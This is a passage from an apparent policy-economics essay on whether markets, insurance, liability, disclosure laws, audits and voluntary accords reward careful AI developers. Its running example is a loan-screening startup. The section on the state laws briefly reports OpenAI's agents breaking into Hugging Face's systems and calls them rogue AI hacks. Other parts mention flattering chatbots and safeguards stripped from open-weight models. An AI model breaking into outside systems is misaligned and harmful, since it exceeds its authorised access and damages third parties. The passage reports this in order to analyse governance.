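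The experts also considered a future in which governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. In that case, their estimate for competition fell from 16.6 to about 7 percent, a larger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities or for weapons and cyberattacks, which both ended at about 12 percent. The experts may think competition is easier to control than those dangers, but the survey didn't specify which efforts to imagine, so each expert may have had different ones in mind.

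## When does the market reward careful developers, and what could make it do so more often?

Developers profit from being careful if buyers can recognise care, if carelessness would hurt the buyer or the seller, and if a good reputation lasts long enough to be worth protecting. Some AI products meet these conditions much better than others.

Suppose the loan-screening startup has 50 banks as customers, and each would pay $40,000 more for a tool that had passed a proper fairness check. The check costs $1 million and would bring in $2 million. But if only a quarter of the banks can tell a proper check from a superficial one, the check brings in only $500,000, and the startup loses money by being careful. An audit that all the banks trusted would make the check profitable again, even if no one's values changed.

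Whether a bank would pay extra depends on who suffers from the tool's mistakes. The bank loses money when the tool approves people who don't repay, so it has good reason to pay for accuracy. When the tool wrongly refuses someone, the bank loses only some interest, unless the applicant can sue or a regulator steps in.

Reputation matters because a seller can save money now by skipping a check that customers won't miss until later. Suppose skipping the check would save a startup $1 million but lose it a reputation that earns an extra $400,000 a year. If the owners plan to stay and discount future income at 10 percent a year, the reputation is worth $4 million to them, far more than the saving. If they expect to sell the company in two years, it is worth only about $700,000 to them, unless the buyer also pays for the reputation. Investors who want a quick exit can therefore weaken a developer's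 reason to be careful.

### Does competition drive out ethical firms?

Shleifer (2004) argues in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?* that competition, and not only greed, spreads conduct that people condemn. If one shoe factory hires children, it can cut its prices. Other owners then earn less, so they are willing to give up less money to avoid hiring children themselves. Similarly, an AI founder who spends a tenth of profits on ethics spends $200,000 when profits are $2 million, but only $50,000 after a price war cuts them to $500,000.

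Competition for investors' money can have the same effect. During the technology bubble around 2000, companies that exaggerated their earnings could raise capital more cheaply, and Shleifer thinks some might not have survived otherwise. The AI founders who felt they had to show investors 90 percent accuracy described a similar pressure.

Shleifer doubts that customers will correct the problem soon, because most want cheap shoes and don't care who made them. Persuasion works better on companies with profits to spare, such as Nike, but rarely on firms struggling to survive. He still expects competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and wealthier people will pay more for ethical conduct. This prospect is less reassuring for AI if a careless system can do great damage in the meantime.

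Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, reach a more favourable conclusion. In their model, the strength of competition makes no difference to how ethically a firm behaves, even if customers prefer the less ethical product. Suppose a seller charges a price p and chooses a level of care a. Care costs the seller c(a) per sale and makes the product worth φ(a) less to customers, who therefore respond to the total p + φ(a). The seller also values the good that care does, at v(a) per sale. If D is the number of sales, the seller wants to maximise

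[p − c(a) + v(a)] × D(p + φ(a))

Now suppose the seller takes slightly more care and lowers the price just enough to keep the same customers. The seller gains v′(a) per sale and loses c′(a) in costs and φ′(a) in price, so the best level of care is where

v′(a) = c′(a) + φ′(a)

D doesn't appear in this condition, so how easily customers would leave makes no difference. When competition is stronger, a careful developer loses more customers, but each customer is also less profitable, and the two effects cancel out.

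Suppose a fairness check costs a startup $2 per loan application and makes its tool worth $1 less to banks because it slows the tool down. If the founders value preventing the resulting harm at $4 per application, they will run the check whether they have one rival or ten.

Dewatripont and Tirole disagree with Shleifer mainly because he expects owners to value ethics less as they become poorer, while they assume owners value ethics equally at any income. Nobody has measured which assumption better describes AI founders.

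The result also fails in several situations common in AI. If competition has reduced the startup's profit to $1 per application, a check that costs $3 in total turns that profit into a $2 loss, and even founders who think the check is worthwhile can't keep paying for it. Dewatripont and Tirole accept this limit and suggest protecting very ethical firms and nonprofits from the most intense competition. The 2025 article *The Morality of Markets. A Critique* gives the limit more weight and argues that competition tends to replace highly ethical suppliers with less ethical ones.

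Prices also have to be flexible. If they are fixed, competition makes conduct worse when customers prefer the less ethical product and better when they prefer the more ethical one. Many chatbots are free, so a company whose chatbot flatters users less can't keep them by cutting the price, although it can offer more features or higher usage limits.

The basic model assumes that the cost of care grows in proportion to sales, but many AI safety tests cost about the same however many customers a product has. If the fairness check costs each company $1 million regardless of volume and the founders value it at $4 per application, it is worthwhile for a company that screens a million applications. If ten companies share those applications equally, the check is worth only $400,000 to each, less than it costs. Dewatripont and Tirole extend their result to some other cost patterns, but in this example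 competition reduces care.

Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, finds that markets with many small firms aren't vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new rivals by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response. A developer that makes software only for children's hospitals might therefore resist pressure that a seller of general chatbots would give in to. An emotional response seems less likely when the misconduct is a biased formula that refuses loans to strangers.

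### What business buyers pay for

Businesses pay for protection when they would otherwise bear the loss. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all offer to cover many business customers' legal costs if a copyright owner sues over what a model produced. Developers don't commonly make a comparable promise for people whom a customer's AI product treats unfairly. This fits the survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, in which more organisations were working to address inaccurate results in 2025 than a year earlier, and fewer were working on fairness.

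Anthropic's sales rose very quickly in 2026, probably because its models became much better at work businesses pay for, such as writing software, rather than because customers were rewarding its reputation for safety. The company has presented itself as safety-minded since 2021, so that reputation can't easily explain why sales rose so fast five years later.

In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to stop training if it lacked adequate safety measures, and its revenue kept growing quickly. If many customers had chosen the company because of that promise, some should have left. But they may not have noticed the change, or may still have considered Anthropic safer than its rivals. A reputation for safety could also help it win contracts when its model and a rival's are about equally good, but we can't tell from total revenue how often that happens.

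### Insurers and courts

Insurance could reward care even if customers don't notice it. If an insurer charged a careless developer $300,000 a year and a careful one $100,000, a $1 million safety check that qualified a developer for the lower rate would pay for itself in five years. The insurer would also have reason to find out which developers were actually careful.

Many American insurers instead seem to be preparing to exclude AI from their policies. They use standard wording from ISO, part of the data company Verisk, and ISO has written three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. The second removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the third only for bodily injury and property damage caused by a company's finished products or work.

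More insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions (Jergler, 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*), but nobody yet knows how many will use them. Most policies don't mention AI, which could lead to disputes over who pays (Rosanes, 2026, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*). John Doyle, head of the insurance broker Marsh, has warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

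An exclusion affects careful and careless firms alike, so it doesn't reward care as a lower premium would. It can still encourage care, because a company without cover has to pay for its own accidents. A bank without cover may also question its suppliers more closely. Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted by Jergler, thinks some insurers may cover AI for an extra premium, which would be better for careful developers if the premium depended on how they worked.

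Lawsuits have begun to make companies pay for some of the harm that their AI does to outsiders. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general that its AI lending model disadvantaged Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. In November 2024 a judge approved a settlement of about $2.3 million with SafeRent, whose software scores rental applicants.

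These sums are fairly small compared with the cost of preventing the harm. If the startup expected to pay $2.5 million at most, a $1 million fairness check would have to lower the chance of paying by more than 40 percentage points to be worthwhile. Legal fees and lost customers would strengthen the case for the check. Developers can learn little about the cost from other settlements. In January 2026 Google and the companion-app company Character.AI agreed to settle several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers but didn't disclose the amounts.

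### Making developers pay for harm

A law that made developers pay for all the harm they caused would, in principle, remove the externality. Developers could choose whatever precautions cost less than the harm they prevent, so nobody would have to decide in advance which tests each product needs.

The main objection to liability is that a small company can't pay for a large disaster. Suppose a startup with $5 million in assets has a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, but the startup can lose only what it has, so its expected payment is $50,000. A $200,000 precaution that halves the risk would reduce expected harm by $2.5 million but save the startup only $25,000. Liability therefore does little to stop the least careful small developers from taking very large risks. Compulsory insurance could help, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

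Victims also have to discover that AI harmed them and prove who was responsible. Someone refused a loan may not know that the bank used an AI tool, and the bank, the startup and the company that made the underlying model can each blame the others.

American states have mostly moved away from liability for frontier models. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a strict bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Later state bills focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). California's replacement, SB 53, lost its liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry, as Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

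### Laws on disclosure and audits

SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois require the largest AI developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. They cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) sets out most of the differences:

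| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with safety plans and audits from January 2028 |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Largest fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

Outsiders can compare companies' published plans, which makes it easier for buyers to recognise careful developers. The laws also forbid materially false statements about whether a company follows its plan, so breaking public safety promises now carries legal risk. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues for starting with this kind of law because detailed rules can't keep up with the technology. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) adds that the information companies disclose can help governments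 write better rules later.

However, the fines are tiny for the companies they cover. At its third-quarter 2026 revenue, Anthropic takes in $3 million about every 24 minutes. A company that must keep its promises also has a reason to promise less, and readers of a vague safety plan learn little about how careful the company is. The laws will therefore work mostly through embarrassment, lost customers and what governments do with the information.

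The definition of a catastrophe is also narrow. It covers only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026, California said the incident didn't meet SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original one (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

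OpenAI may still face consequences under other laws. California's attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company for information in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

Audits help because disclosure alone relies on companies to describe their own conduct. Legislators removed mandatory outside checks from both SB 53 and RAISE before passing them, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, so Illinois will be the first of these states to test such checks. An auditor may hesitate to criticise a company that pays it. The Illinois law has conflict-of-interest rules, but it will take some years to learn how well they work.

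The strictest state bills failed, while those that resembled what leading companies already did became law. OpenAI has endorsed the state model as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Such laws may do little to improve the most careful companies, but they can stop others from falling far behind, and they make it harder for the careful ones to break their promises. The federal government could still override these laws or challenge them in court, KPMG (2026) warns.

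The European Union's AI Act covers more models and more kinds of harm than any of these state laws. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine their makers a year later. The strictest rules apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Commission can also apply them to smaller models it considers dangerous enough.

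The Act also regulates AI according to its use. It treats software that judges people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so the loan-screening startup would have to manage risks, check its data and allow for human oversight, however small its model was. These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them until as late as December 2027. A long delay would give careless sellers more time to win customers before the rules apply.

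### Penalties, rewards and promises

Han and colleagues used their model, in which developers imitate whoever earns more, to compare ways of encouraging safety. In the earlier example, if half of all developers are unsafe, an unsafe one earns on average 20 more per round than a safe one. Safety starts to spread only when fines cost unsafe developers an average of more than 20 per round. If inspectors catch only one unsafe developer in four, each fine must exceed 80.

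Rewarding each safe developer with more than 20 per round would have the same effect on what developers copy, but someone would have to keep paying, and with 100 safe developers the total would be over 2,000 per round. Once everyone complies with a rule backed by fines, the only enforcement cost is the inspections.

Fines have a different disadvantage. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), Han and colleagues find that punishing all unsafe conduct can reduce welfare when the danger is low, because it slows useful innovation. But they count only developers' payoffs as welfare, so they overstate this problem for products that hurt outsiders.

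*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) studies a compromise in which pairs of developers can promise each other to be safe, and only those who break the promise are punished. When speed is harmless, developers can decline to promise without being punished. When the race is dangerous, promises backed by punishment make unsafe conduct much less common, according to *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), a summary of this research.

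The state laws partly resemble this approach, because each company writes its own safety plan and can be fined for lying about whether it follows the plan. Unlike in the model, though, a large developer must have a plan. The models also assume that others can find out who broke a promise, which is difficult when a company's most powerful systems are still secret.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that the accord asks for:

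1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. This includes preventing them from breaking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the whole process and receives the auditors' reports.

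The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord creates no legal duties, although it mentions that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The accord names no penalty for breaking it, so it includes the promise but not the punishment in Han and colleagues' models. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the results private, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). A customer or investor may therefore be unable to tell a company that follows the accord closely from one that barely follows it.

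The accord could still do some good. A board committee that receives bad news in writing can't easily claim later that it didn't know, and a public promise gives employees something to hold their managers to. But on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu (2026) mentions that report in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* and writes that Amodei called the accord only "a start". Gan's model also suggests that the accord could make the race safer without slowing it.

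### Conditions on contracts and investments

Governments buy a lot of software and can refuse to buy AI that nobody has tested properly. Suppose a public lender offers a contract worth $3 million in profit to a company whose tool has passed a fairness check. If the check costs $1 million, it is worthwhile for any startup with more than a one-in-three chance of winning. Once the startup has paid for the check, its private customers also benefit if it sells them the same version.

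An April 2025 White House memo told US federal agencies to test AI before using it for decisions with serious effects on people. How well this works depends on what the agencies test for and whether they reject products that fail. Government funding can also discourage stricter rules. CSIS notes that the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan recommended limiting AI funding for states whose regulations it considered burdensome. Whether public purchasing makes developers more careful remains largely untested.

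Investors can similarly hold back part of their money until a company meets a condition. Under its agreement with SoftBank, OpenAI stood to lose up to $20 billion if it didn't restructure in time. An investor could use the same kind of clause to require an outside safety test. In a $5 million investment, for example, the last $1 million might depend on the startup passing a fairness check.

But a sought-after startup can take money from an investor who asks for less. The careful investor then loses a good investment, and the startup skips the check anyway. Pension funds and other backers could reduce this problem by requiring every venture fund they support to use the same clause. They would still need someone who could judge the test, since few of the venture investors in Reframe Venture's survey rated their own firms as good at assessing AI risks. Such clauses also don't affect companies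 that fund themselves from their earnings, or hobbyists who need no investment.

### What rules cost small developers

Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance doesn't depend on a company's size. A $1 million compliance check uses up a fifth of the money of a startup that has raised $5 million, but a company the size of Anthropic earns that much in about eight minutes. If strict rules drive careful small firms out of business, large companies face less competition and may have less reason to improve.

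In *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?*, Lee, Larsen and colleagues (2019) tested how more than a thousand managers might react to different AI rules. Managers who read about a general AI law planned to use AI in about 16 percent fewer business processes than those who read nothing about regulation. The reduction was more significant among firms with less than $10 million in revenue. Rules for a particular industry had a smaller effect.

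Every kind of rule in the experiment also made managers consider safety more important, even though the comparison group had also read a paragraph about bias, safety and privacy. But the managers were stating intentions in an online survey, well before the present boom, and most were deciding whether to use AI, not how to build it. So the experiment is better evidence that regulation gets managers' attention than of how much it would cost AI startups today.

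The American state laws largely avoid this problem by putting their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Voluntary arrangements can still disadvantage small companies if only the largest help to design them. In August 2026 the leading AI companies met at the White House to discuss a voluntary framework for frontier models, and smaller labs objected that the government was keeping the rulebook private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Companies need to be able to read a standard before they can prepare to meet it or show their customers that they do.

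Shared tests could lower costs further. If 100 makers of loan-screening tools split the cost of a $2 million testing service evenly, each would pay $20,000. Banks could then compare all the tools on equal terms, as long as the service tested each one on realistic data and the banks trusted the results.

### Do rules for frontier labs reach everyone else?

A rule for frontier labs also affects many small developers, because products built on the labs' models inherit their safeguards. If the rule leads a lab to make its model better at refusing requests for help with a cyberattack, thousands of products improve at no cost to their developers. For this kind of danger, regulating a few labs is far cheaper than inspecting every developer.

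It does much less about harm that depends on how a developer uses a model. None of the three American state laws would make the loan-screening startup check whether it treats applicants fairly, since its model is too small or belongs to someone else, and unfair refusals don't count as a catastrophe. Rules for particular uses, such as the EU's rules on credit, cover such harm. A regulator can also enforce these rules through the banks, which are fewer and easier to find than the founders who sell them software.

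Neither approach reaches a hobbyist who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model at home. Laws against particular harms still apply to that person, and governments can pressure the websites and payment companies that help such models spread. That partly worked with Civitai, but rules for websites can't remove copies that people have already downloaded.
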